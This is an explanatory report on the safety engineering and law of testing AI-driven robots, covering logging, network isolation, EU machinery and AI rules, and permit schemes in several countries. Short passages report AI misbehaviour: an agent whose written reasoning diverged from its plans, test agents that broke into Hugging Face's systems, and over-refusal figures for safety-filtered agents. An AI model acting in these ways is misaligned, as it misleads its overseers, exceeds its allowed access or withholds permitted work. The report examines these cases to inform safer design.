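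Logs help investigators find out which part failed. The operator should record the spoken request, the camera images, the planner's instructions, the filter's decisions, the robot's actual movements and the version of every model. Some VLAs also write out their next steps in words, which the Gemini Robotics 1.5 team presents as an aid to safety. Such text is an unreliable record by itself. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an experiment in which an agent discussed the obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans.

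### What the safeguards cost

A filter that blocks dangerous actions may also block useful ones. Qin and colleagues recorded no false refusals in their simulation, but they attribute this to its clear line between permitted and forbidden actions, and they expect some in practice. *AgentBoundary* (2026) measured the problem in software agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5 per cent of unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 per cent of authorised tasks that looked risky. A household robot that erred in the same way might refuse to chop vegetables or clean a toilet, which would give its owner a reason to turn the filter off.

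Blocking an action can also leave a job half done. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises safeguards that simply abort the task, because many household dangers arise partway through a harmless request. If a robot stops cooking and leaves the hob on, the danger grows. The robot needs a safe way to finish, such as turning off the hob and calling someone. In the trials by Qin and colleagues, the layer recovered from 90.7 per cent of failures, compared with 33.4 per cent when the agent controlled the robot directly. Returning the robot to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3 per cent of the time, and software cannot undo some physical effects, such as spilled coffee.

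The checks before each action added less than a millionth of a second of delay in nearly all cases. On a real robot, passing messages between programs would add an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call. A controller that updates an arm every millisecond could spend up to half of each cycle waiting for such a call, so the limits that must act fastest belong in the controller itself. Waiting for a person's approval takes far longer. The trials simulated people's decisions at random, so they provide no evidence about how long people take or how well they judge.

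### The network is a second boundary

Locking a robot in a laboratory does not necessarily keep its data there. According to Hansen and Xu, developers reach Google's new planner through an online service and can stream live video and audio to it. Anything the robot's cameras capture may then leave the building. Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot can collect data in places that a fixed camera never covers. Information can also enter from outside when the planner searches the web or the manufacturer sends new software.

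The usual precaution is to put the robot on its own network, with no connection to office computers, door locks or lifts. A gateway between this network and the internet blocks all traffic except to approved addresses and logs the traffic it allows. The operator also switches off radios the robot does not need, since a mobile data connection or a visitor's Wi-Fi hotspot would bypass the gateway.

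The operator should then try to reach the outside from the robot's own computer, because a boundary that looks closed may have a gap. In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Those agents controlled no robots, so the incident provides no evidence of how often a robot would escape or hurt anyone.

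Full separation rules out a planner that runs in the cloud. Some VLAs can run on the robot, including the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), but the operator still needs a local planner or a person who gives the robot one short instruction at a time. An operator who keeps the cloud planner has to make sure the robot can reach a safe state when the connection drops.

Signed updates let the robot check that new software came from the manufacturer and has not been altered. The manufacturer uses a secret key to create a digital signature for each file. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the file if the check fails. It should also reject old versions with known security flaws, even if their signatures are valid. The manufacturer can still sign a faulty update, so the operator should decide when to install each one and try it first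 on a robot in the closed site.

The provider of a cloud model can change it without sending any file to the robot. If the provider allows it, the operator should specify an exact version of the model and have the robot stop work when the service offers a different one. New instructions for the planner, a new tool or a different gripper can also change what the robot does, so the operator should retest the robot after any of these changes too.

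A retest should repeat the physical measurements, such as stopping distance, and a fixed set of semantic scenarios. The scenarios should include requests that look risky but that the robot should carry out. Without them, the operator won't notice if an update makes the robot refuse useful work. To compare versions, the operator can use the method in Gemini Robotics 1.5, which alternated between models on the same robot in the same work cell. Testing one model in the morning and the other in the afternoon could make a change in lighting look like a difference between the models.

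## Which laws begin to apply when the robot leaves the laboratory

The operator mostly decides how to test a robot inside a closed site. Once the robot leaves, laws on product safety, AI and privacy impose further duties, which begin at different points. In a hypothetical example, a company in Germany has built a 60 kg walking robot that carries boxes and follows spoken instructions. The company plans to show the robot at a trade fair in April 2027, lend it to a customer's warehouse in September and test it on a street in spring 2028.

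### In the laboratory

The main product safety law for robots in the EU is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It does not cover machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A humanoid that a university orders from a catalogue does not qualify for this exclusion, because its manufacturer designed it for general sale. Under the European Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive, which has the same exclusion, machines that stay in a laboratory permanently for general research do not qualify either.

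The German company may not need the exclusion. A manufacturer's main duties begin only when it places a machine on the market or puts it into service, and the company has done neither with a prototype on a test stand. It must still protect its staff, because EU rules on work equipment apply in laboratories too.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it reaches the market or enters service. The German company wants to sell its robot, so it has to rely on Article 2(8). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces both exemptions.

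That exemption expressly excludes real-world testing, the temporary trial of an AI system outside a laboratory before it is marketed. This makes sense for robots, since passers-by have not agreed to take part in a test. Article 2(6) contains no such limit, so a university could argue that a purely scientific robot remains exempt on the street. A company with a product to sell could not make that argument. Even if the university's robot were exempt, machinery, traffic and privacy law would still apply.

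### At the trade fair

In April the robot does not yet meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements, but the company may still show it. Under Article 4, EU countries may not prevent the display of a non-compliant machine at a trade fair, exhibition, demonstration or similar event if a visible sign makes clear that the machine does not comply and will not be supplied until it does. The company can take orders for a future, compliant version, but it cannot supply the prototype to a visitor.

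During demonstrations, the company must also take "adequate measures" to protect people. The regulation does not define "adequate", so the company has to use its own risk assessment to decide which measures are enough. A barrier around the robot is the obvious minimum.

The rule for fairs protects only the display of a product that does not yet comply. It is a poor fit when a shopping centre hires the robot to dance, because the robot is then already doing a job. It would also have been a poor fit for an outing like the one in Macau, since the tutoring centre was advertising its own services and had no robot to sell.

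### In the customer's warehouse

In September the company lends the robot to a customer, free of charge, to move boxes. This is the biggest legal step so far. EU law defines making a machine available on the market as any supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, paid or unpaid, and placing it on the market as the first such supply in the EU. The free loan therefore counts as placing the robot on the market, even if the contract calls it a pilot.

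The company could instead keep the robot and have its own engineers run it in the warehouse. It would then not be supplying the robot to anyone, but it might still be putting it into service, which means using it for the first time for its intended purpose. A robot that moves dummy boxes in a fenced corner while engineers measure its stopping distance is still being tested, but it has been put into service once it moves the customer's real orders as part of a normal shift. The same duties apply to a company that builds robots only for its own warehouses, because the regulation covers manufacturers even if they sell nothing.

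Before the handover, the company must assess the risks, meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation and compile technical documentation. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the robot meets those requirements, before signing a declaration of conformity and attaching the CE mark. It must keep the documents for at least ten years. Authorities may ask for the source code if they need it to check compliance. A dealer who imports humanoids from China and rents them out for events must check that the manufacturer has done all this, since renting also counts as supply.

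According to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, manufacturers must follow the Machinery Directive until 19 January 2027 and only the regulation from 20 January, with no period in which they can choose between the two. A declaration may cite both laws if the machine satisfies both. Dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under the directive before the deadline. The deadline applies to each individual machine, not to its design, so a robot that leaves the factory for its first customer in February 2027 must meet the new rules even if its design dates from 2025.

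The customer can also take on a manufacturer's duties by making a substantial modification, which is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates or increases a risk. The risk must require either new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough, or new guards that involve changing its safety controls. A warehouse could cross this threshold without physically altering the robot, by using a few hours of training data to teach it to carry tall stacks of glass.

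### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a mobile robot

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery that carries out all its essential safety functions in its working area without constant interaction with an operator. Such a machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices or be able to detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, and it must do both if the risk assessment requires it. An enclosure could work in a warehouse, but only detection is practical on a pavement.

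When a machine has a remote supervisor, European Union law allows that person only to start it, stop it and move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive. Someone who steers the machine remotely is a driver and comes under different rules. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part or if it receives no valid signal within a set time. If that rule applied to aircraft, one like Alauda's, which held its throttle when the radio link failed, would break it.

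Further requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as those that go on learning. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings during learning if the change could create a hazard. The machine must record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep each record for a year. A separate log of safety software versions must cover five years.

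The limit to a defined task is awkward for manufacturers of robots controlled by general AI models, because the selling point of these robots is that nobody has to define their tasks in advance. A manufacturer could write "household work" in the instructions, but it would then have to assess the risks of all household work, including handling bleach. A narrower definition, such as moving closed boxes of up to 10 kg between marked shelves, is much easier to defend, which gives manufacturers a legal reason to sell a general robot for a specific job.

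The regulation's rules on stopping are awkward for humanoids. After a normal stop, a machine must cut power to its motors unless it needs the power for operational reasons and monitors the stop. Travel is exempt from these requirements, but braking must be safe on all permitted ground. Where safety requires it, the driver must also have an independent emergency device that can stop the machine when the main device fails or has no power. A walking robot can hardly meet this last requirement while upright, because it needs power to balance.

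Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must design the machine to come as close to that objective as possible. A humanoid manufacturer could argue that this applies to balance. An inspector could reply that a wheeled base already solves the problem and that the manufacturer chose legs. That reply is stronger if the robot works in a flat warehouse than if it works in a building with stairs.

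### How the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation now divide robots

Until July 2026, machinery belonged to Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, so the manufacturer of a robot with high-risk AI had to prepare for the full requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to Section B. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* by ERTICO, a European transport technology association. Older advice that robot manufacturers must meet both sets of requirements is therefore out of date. The EU's consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation from 29 May 2026 also predates the change.

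Only the AI Act's classification rule, its new article on real-world testing and its final provisions now apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes will also apply once the Machinery Regulation has its own AI requirements. The Commission must add those requirements to the Regulation's Annex III, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, cybersecurity, quality management, logs and monitoring after sale, so manufacturers will face much the same demands as before, but in one law.

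In May, before the change was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described it as a shift towards product safety rules for each sector. It advised manufacturers to assess risks using current technical standards until harmonised standards, which are European standards that create a legal presumption of compliance, become available. Until harmonised standards exist for AI in machinery, manufacturers may also use those written for the AI Act.

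A robot's AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in the Act, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. AI that serves only convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

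The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of machine-learning systems that show self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. If the German company detects people and stops the robot with a neural network that keeps learning, that network would be high-risk. If the company uses a conventional laser scanner instead, the model that chooses the robot's movements could still injure someone, so it would meet the first condition. But that model has no safety function under the Machinery Regulation, so on a plain reading it needs no independent assessment and is not high-risk. The scanner is probably the better engineering choice, but using it means the least predictable part of the robot is regulated more lightly. The general rule that errors in control logic must not create hazards still applies to the movement model.

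It is also unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale, as many robot models do, counts as self-evolving. The regulation does not define the term. It requires an assessment of the machine's "intended evolution" after it reaches the market, which suggests that such a network does not count. However, someone could argue that any behaviour a machine learns has evolved. The answer determines whether an independent body examines the system, so the company should ask such a body before it fixes the design.

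| Date | What changes for robots |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk classification applies to AI in products, and the new AI requirements for machinery apply |

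The December 2027 date matters for robots that identify strangers by their faces or infer their emotions. These robots can fall under Annex III of the AI Act, and the exception for machinery does not remove the Annex III duties. Emotion recognition at work is already illegal in the EU except for medical or safety reasons, so the warehouse cannot use the robot to infer whether its staff are bored.

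The Machinery Regulation may not cover some home robots, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. Radio equipment remains in Section A, so the full AI Act could apply to a home robot but not to a similar warehouse robot. The Omnibus limits this effect. For example, an independent check that concerns only the use of the radio spectrum does not make a product's AI high-risk.

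Providers of AI that interacts directly with people, such as a robot that talks, must also make sure that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The exception for high-risk machinery appears to remove the duty for some robots, but their high-risk classification does not apply until August 2028. A short spoken notice is easy to add, and it is useful on a humanoid because a bystander may reasonably wonder whether a person is speaking through it.

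### On the street

Even if a robot already has a CE mark for use in a warehouse, the company has to repeat its risk assessment for the street, and national or local authorities decide whether the robot may use the pavement.

The EU's Machinery Regulation still applies to a delivery robot that travels at walking pace on the pavement. It does not apply to a driverless car, because EU vehicle approval law covers motor vehicles with at least four wheels and a design speed above 25 kilometres an hour. Drones have their own aviation rules. The AI Act's exemption for development work does not cover trials outside the laboratory. Article 60a, which the European Union added in the Omnibus, lets member states decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery.

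### Filming passers-by

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the robot's cameras capture people who can be recognised. Deleting the images a second later reduces the risk to those people, but the GDPR still applies. The company that decides why and how the robot films is responsible for complying. If the manufacturer also receives the video to train its models, it is responsible for that use.

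The company needs a legal basis for filming. It cannot realistically get consent from everyone on a pavement, so it will usually rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the people in view. Avoiding a collision is a strong reason to process an image for a moment, but keeping it for months to train a model is much harder to justify. It would help if the robot itself blurred faces and number plates. Face recognition needs a stronger legal basis because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people.

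People must also be told who is filming them and why. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about body cameras worn by Stockholm ticket inspectors, that people filmed by such cameras are entitled to this information at the time of filming. A moving robot can display the main points on its body, with a code that links to the rest. If the robot will systematically monitor public places on a large scale, the company must assess the effects on privacy before the monitoring starts.

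The GDPR can also apply to private owners. It excludes purely personal and household activity, but the EU Court of Justice held in 2014 that a home security camera covering a public street did not qualify. By that reasoning, someone who takes a humanoid robot into public with its cameras recording probably has duties under the GDPR.

### The United States

American law has no single counterpart to the Machinery Regulation and no general licence for robots. The responsible agency depends on how the robot is used. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most workplaces, including private laboratories. It has no standard specific to robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guards, and the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. If the German company lent its prototype to a warehouse in Ohio, the warehouse would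 have to protect its workers, but neither company would need federal approval of the robot's mechanical safety beforehand.

When a family buys the same robot, the Consumer Product Safety Commission becomes responsible for overseeing its safety. The commission can seek a recall but does not approve most products before sale. On public roads, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for motor vehicles, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. States and cities make most of the rules for pavement robots, so San José and Glendale have been writing their own. Commercial pilots of drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) generally need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration and must keep the drone in sight.

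The closest parallel to the European sign at trade fairs is a rule of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most radio equipment before sale. A company may show an unauthorised device at a fair if a conspicuous notice states that nobody may sell or lease it until the FCC has authorised it. The notice concerns the robot's radio, not its physical safety.

The American arrangement lets a prototype start useful work sooner, but it also lets a robot reach a shopping centre before anyone outside the company has seen a risk assessment. That leaves much of the checking to local officials, insurers and, after an injury, the courts. Europe also often relies on the manufacturer's own assessment, but requires the manufacturer to write it down and show it on request.

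### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law specific to humanoids. Great Britain still uses the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which implemented the EU's old directive and contain the same laboratory exclusion. The EU's new regulation will apply in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit arrangements. A consumer robot that falls outside the machinery rules must meet the general requirement that products be safe.

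In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 covers many situations that other laws do not. An employer must protect its staff and, as far as is reasonably practicable, anyone else its business exposes to risk. The duty would cover spectators at a robot show and pedestrians near a company's delivery robot. It would not normally cover a teenager who takes a humanoid into town for fun, since the teenager is not running a business. UK data protection law resembles the GDPR. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers self-driving vehicles on roads, not robots on pavements.

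### Export controls and foreign-made robots

Taking the prototype to a fair outside the EU is an export, even if the robot returns the following week. The EU, UK and US export control lists cover robots designed for explosive munitions environments, high radiation or very high altitudes. An ordinary warehouse humanoid does not match those descriptions, but its thermal camera, motion sensors or processors may appear elsewhere on the lists. In the United States, showing controlled technical information to a foreign engineer can also count as an export. The company should check the robot's components and software against the lists before it books a stand.

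Restrictions on foreign-made machines have gone furthest for drones and cars. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 bars US federal agencies from buying or operating drones from manufacturers linked to China and certain other countries. In December 2025 the FCC stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones, with some exceptions, but owners may keep using models it had already approved. The Commerce Department has banned Chinese- and Russian-linked automated driving software from new passenger vehicles, starting with model year 2027.

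Ground robots have attracted similar proposals. The American Security Robotics Act, a bill in Congress, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other designated countries. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs. Neither the bill nor the investigation by itself prevents a private buyer from using a Chinese humanoid.

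### Location and legal consequence

| Location | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Staff protection applies; the AI Act exempts development work; the machinery exclusion needs a research design and temporary use | OSHA rules protect private-sector staff | The 1974 Act applies, with a similar machinery exclusion |
| Trade fair | A non-compliant robot needs a sign and adequate protection for visitors | An unauthorised radio device needs a notice; OSHA rules cover staff | The exhibitor must protect staff and visitors |
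| Customer's warehouse | Supply or first real use triggers the manufacturer's duties and the CE mark | The employer must control hazards; no general federal approval of the robot | The 2008 machinery rules apply, and the employer must keep the equipment safe |
| Street | The AI Act exemption for development work ends; local permission and the GDPR apply | State and city rules apply to pavement robots, federal rules to cars and drones | The 1974 Act covers businesses; road and data protection law apply |
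| Private home | Machinery, radio or low-voltage law applies, depending on the product | The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall | Machinery or general product safety law applies |
| Fair abroad | Controlled robots, components or software need an export licence | A licence or an exception for temporary exports may be necessary | Controlled items need an export licence |

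## Obtaining permission for trials in public places

A company that wants to test a robot on a street usually needs permission from a road authority, a city or a county, even if the robot is already certified. Permit systems differ widely because most governments wrote them for one kind of machine, such as a delivery robot or a driverless car. An applicant can compare them by asking which robots they cover and where, what evidence they require, who must supervise the trial, how long permission lasts and who can withdraw it.

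| System | Robots and place | Evidence | Supervision | Duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Mateo County | Mobile robots at businesses that serve the public | Safety plans, incident logs, outside audits | Trained person on the premises | One year | County |
| Miami-Dade County (draft) | Delivery robots on pavements | Identification, area, insurance | Real-time monitoring | Up to one year | County or city |
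| Japan | Small remotely operated vehicles on pavements | Advance notification | Remote operator | No fixed term | Prefectural public safety commission |
| South Korea | Certified outdoor robots on pavements | Tests of 16 safety items | Operator, at a distance | While the certificate is valid | Certification body |
| California | Driverless cars on roads named in the permit | Earlier testing, insurance, safety plans | Driver at first, then a remote link | Two years for testing | State agencies |
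| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Certain high-risk AI systems, at places named in a plan | Testing plan | Qualified staff | Six months, extendable once | National authority |

### San Mateo County's ordinance

San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, has required permits for robots in businesses since 29 October 2026. The rules apply only in unincorporated areas, which belong to no city, so they do not cover most of the county's restaurants and shops.

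According to National Law Review, a covered robot is an untethered and at least partly autonomous machine that mimics, replaces or supplements human movement or activity. It must also work at an establishment that sells goods or services and serves the public. This definition covers wheeled robots that carry plates or scrub supermarket floors, although the press wrote mostly about humanoids. The county therefore did not have to define "humanoid", which the industry has failed to do.

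The ordinance excludes stationary kiosks, fixed-path automation, robots used only in private homes, and personal-use toys under 30 pounds (14 kg). A Unitree R1 is too heavy to count as a toy. The fixed-path exclusion could cause disputes, because the owner of a dancing humanoid might claim that its preset routine is a fixed path. The county has good reason to reject that reading, since a robot can drift during a routine and kick someone.

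A business needs a permit for each robot and each location, though one application can cover several robots and locations. It must renew the permit every year, and get a new or updated one before adding a robot or moving one to an address the permit does not list. A risk assessment likewise does not carry over to a new place.

The application must include plans and certifications for emergency manual shutdown, accessible pathways, battery safety, insurance, privacy and human supervision, and for food safety where relevant. The business must also state the robot's manufacturer and model, and submit logs of incidents and malfunctions, recall notices and third-party safety audits. Whenever the robot works in an area open to customers or the public, at least one trained supervisor must be on the premises.

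The shutdown plan and the outside audit are harder requirements to meet for a humanoid than for a floor scrubber. The plan should specify how a standing robot gets down before the power goes off. The auditor needs criteria to audit against, but the planned standard for balancing robots will not cover places open to the public, so two auditors could apply different tests to the same humanoid.

The workforce duties are separate from the safety duties. For each robot and location, the business must assess the economic impact and commit to at least one of three measures. It can move displaced workers to equivalent jobs at equal or better pay and keep them for at least six months. It can give them 60 days' written notice and at least four weeks' pay as severance. Or it can pay the county an automation impact fee, which funds job transition services.

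Once it has a permit, the business must report material changes in the robot's use, operation or location within five business days of discovering them. If it has reason to believe that the robot has harmed a person or animal, or threatened public safety, it must stop the robot immediately and report the incident, also within five business days. It must keep a public complaint log, retain its records for three years after the permit expires and allow inspections on reasonable notice. The county can impose fines and suspend or revoke the permit.

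The ordinance would probably not have applied to the outing in Macau, because the robot was in a public lane and the tutoring centre it was advertising was elsewhere.

### The case for the ordinance and the cost of a supervisor

Ray Mueller, the county supervisor (an elected member of its governing board) who proposed the ordinance, raised fire as his first concern. He had seen the effects of thermal runaway in batteries through the county's Emergency Services Council, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026). He also argued that humanoids could obstruct an evacuation, and that lost service jobs would leave the county with more people to support and less tax revenue.

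KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* reports that Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council raised the issues of accessibility, hazardous materials and who is accountable when something goes wrong. A spokesman for the firefighters' union said lithium-ion fires burn hotter than ordinary ones, release more toxins and require special equipment. Mueller wants permit fees to help pay for responding to such fires.

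The fire argument is sound, but it also applies to electric bicycles and scooters, which carry similar batteries into the same buildings. Obstruction is a better reason to single out robots, because a large machine that stops in a doorway can trap people, which a parked scooter seldom does.

Mueller also wants permits to give the county data on how many robots are at work, where they are and what goes wrong with them. He told KQED that such data is "like gold to public agencies". Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that there is any hurry. He believes that humanoids capable of practical tasks are at least ten years away, because they walk well but handle objects badly. But robots that can't do practical tasks can still hurt people, as happened in China when humanoids used for entertainment kicked children.

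The ordinance grew between August and October. In August Mueller said that he did not intend to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it, and the board told staff to draft an ordinance. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) describes the September draft as covering battery-powered robots in spaces accessible to workers or the public. The board advanced that draft 4–0, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). The final definition requires an establishment that serves the public, which seems to exclude closed warehouses. Lind had said that pilots were already under way in warehouses, factories and home cleaning, so the workforce duties may not cover many of the jobs that worried her.

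The main economic objection to requiring a supervisor on the premises is that it may cancel the saving from remote operation, which lets one person watch several robots. For example, if a remote supervisor earns 30 dollars an hour and watches ten robots in ten shops, supervision costs 3 dollars per robot-hour. If each shop must also hire an on-site supervisor at the same wage, the cost rises to 33 dollars. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, charges only 30 dollars an hour for cleaning by a remotely supervised humanoid.

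But the ordinance requires a trained person on the premises, not a separate employee for each robot. If a waiter already on duty spends a tenth of the shift on the robot, the illustrative cost is 6 dollars per robot-hour. The objection is therefore weak for a busy restaurant but strong for a building that is open to the public without staff, such as an office lobby at night. Tau's work in private homes needs no county permit.

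However, a low-cost supervisor may supervise poorly. A waiter carrying four plates, for example, cannot press a stop button. The county could ask applicants to show how quickly the supervisor can reach the robot during the busiest hour. It could also use its incident data to decide when a type of robot no longer needs someone on site. Japan and South Korea already allow delivery robots to operate without someone on site.

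### Delivery robots in Florida

Florida's cities have less freedom to restrict delivery robots than San Mateo County. According to Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026), state law gives the robots much the same rights on the pavement as pedestrians, so a city cannot ban them or cap their number. A Florida city could not copy Glendale's limit of 30 robots per operator.

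Cities can still regulate how the robots behave. In March 2026 Miami Beach began requiring a permit for each robot, lights and audible signals, and continuous monitoring, and limited the robots' hours and zones, according to Infobae's *Miami Beach impone restricciones a los robots de delivery y fija reglas* (2026). Coral Gables followed in June with rules that limit robots to 11 kilometres an hour, require them always to give way to pedestrians and let them wait for no more than 30 minutes. Its vice-mayor, Rhonda Anderson, complained that robots kept to the middle of the pavement and left no room for wheelchairs or pushchairs, which could force people into the traffic. The city gave the operator Serve Robotics six months to adapt.

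Miami-Dade County, which surrounds both cities, drafted a wider ordinance and scheduled the final vote for 17 November 2026. If commissioners approved it, it would take effect ten days later unless the mayor vetoed it. Operators would need a permit, valid for up to one year, from the county in unincorporated areas and from the city elsewhere. They would have to monitor their robots in real time and report any injury or property damage within 24 hours, compared with five business days in San Mateo. These details come from Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026).

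The draft limits robots to 8 miles an hour on most pavements and 6 where many people walk. With a delay of half a second and the same brakes, the illustrative delivery robot from the buffer calculation needs about 5 metres to stop from 8 miles an hour and about 3.1 from 6. If a child stepped out of a shop doorway 4 metres ahead, the robot could stop in time only from the lower speed.

Infobae reports that a robot must stop completely before a crossing and may then travel at up to 10 miles an hour, but according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*, robots must stay out of crossings. Infobae's version is more plausible, because a robot that could never cross a road could serve only one block. The draft also forbids robots to obstruct crossings, which may explain WLRN's version.

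An applicant has to identify each robot, describe where it will operate and name a contact who can be reached at any hour. These details don't show whether the robot gives way to a wheelchair, the problem Anderson complained about. For that, the county would have to rely on inspections and fines of 250 or 500 dollars. Roy Coley, a county official, estimated that enforcement would need three new employees at 251,773 dollars a year and warned that revenue from permits and fines might not cover this. Covering it with fines alone would take about 504 fines of 500 dollars every year.

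Micky Steinberg, the commissioner who sponsored the ordinance, wants the board to receive a report after a year so that the board can correct unintended effects. The report would be a useful safeguard if the county counted near misses and blocked wheelchairs as well as injuries.

By contrast, section 794 of the San Francisco Public Works Code permits delivery robots on pavements only for research and development tests. When the city created the scheme in 2017, it required a person within 30 feet (9 metres) of each robot. The section provides no further stage of permission for robots that do well in a trial.

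### From a special zone to a national law in Japan

Japan allowed walking robots on public roads long before most countries had considered doing so. In November 2003, the government approved a special zone (*tokku*) for robot testing in Fukuoka Prefecture. In a special zone, the government relaxes a particular national rule as an experiment. The trials needed one because the Road Traffic Act requires police permission for unusual uses of a road, and the police had no established way to handle walking robots.

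Between 2004 and 2007 a laboratory at Waseda University tested two-legged robots at several places in the zone. *Intersection of "Tokku" Special Zone, Robots, and the Law* (Weng et al., 2015) calls these the world's first tests of two-legged robots on public roads. Atsuo Takanishi, who led the laboratory, co-wrote the paper, so it is a participant's account. The paper mainly argues that tests in a special zone reveal gaps in the law as well as faults in the robot. For example, a legged machine fitted neither the rules for vehicles nor those for pedestrians.

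Delivery robots went through a similar process from 2020. At first, staff walked close behind them. In April 2022, Panasonic announced that it had received Japan's first permit to run such robots on public roads under remote supervision alone, in a planned neighbourhood in Fujisawa.

On 1 April 2023, Japan's revised Road Traffic Act created a category of remotely operated small vehicles. They may be up to 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, about the size of an electric wheelchair, and may travel at up to 6 kilometres an hour. They must have an emergency stop device, follow pedestrian rules and give way to people on foot. The operator no longer needs a permit for each trial but must notify the prefecture's public safety commission in advance, and the commission can give instructions to an operator who breaks the rules.

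Japan's lawmakers dropped the requirement for an attendant but kept a low speed limit. The illustrative delivery robot needs only about 1.5 metres to stop from 6 kilometres an hour, less than a third of the distance it needs at Miami-Dade's general limit. A slow robot also gives a remote supervisor more time to react, so another country that copied the remote supervision but doubled the speed limit could not rely on Japan's experience.

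The category is for small vehicles that carry people or goods. A humanoid that hands out leaflets does not fit it, and a walking delivery robot may not either. The kind of robot Waseda tested in Fukuoka could therefore still need individual police permission.

### South Korea's certified robots

South Korean law used to class a delivery robot as a motor vehicle, which kept it off the pavement. From 2019 companies could apply for a regulatory sandbox exemption, in which the government suspends a specific rule for one company in a stated place for a limited time. Robotis, a Korean manufacturer, obtained one in December 2019 for delivery robots in the Magok district of Seoul. The government required an attendant to accompany the robot, but later relaxed this condition as companies gained experience with remote control.

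In autumn 2023, two amended laws replaced the exemptions with a general rule that a robot with an operational safety certification may use the pavement and counts as a pedestrian. The certification covers 16 items and is open to outdoor robots that weigh up to 500 kg and travel at up to 15 km/h, with lower speed limits for heavier robots. The operator must have insurance.

Linking the speed limit to mass is better than setting a single limit, because speed and mass both determine how hard a robot hits someone. The top speed of 15 kilometres an hour is still high for a pavement. A 40 kg robot carries about 350 joules at that speed, compared with 56 joules at Japan's limit.

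Certification also applies to the robot, not the place. This saves a company from applying to every district, but a certified robot may enter a street that is narrower or more crowded than any in its tests. San Mateo County instead requires a permit for every address, which creates more paperwork. It would be reasonable to combine one national test of the robot with a short local check of the route.

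Both countries allowed robots to operate without attendants after trials with attendants. Operators elsewhere should be careful about using attended trials to argue that a robot is safe without an attendant, because a trial may have had no injuries only because the attendant kept pulling the robot back from the kerb. The record of a trial should therefore include every intervention and an estimate of what would have happened without it.

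### California's separate permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a driverless car with a driver, testing it without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. In the first stage, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and can take over. In the second, the company must have a communications link to the car and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with it. For deployment, the company must also define the roads and conditions in which the car can drive itself and equip it to record data before a crash. The company needs $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee at every stage.

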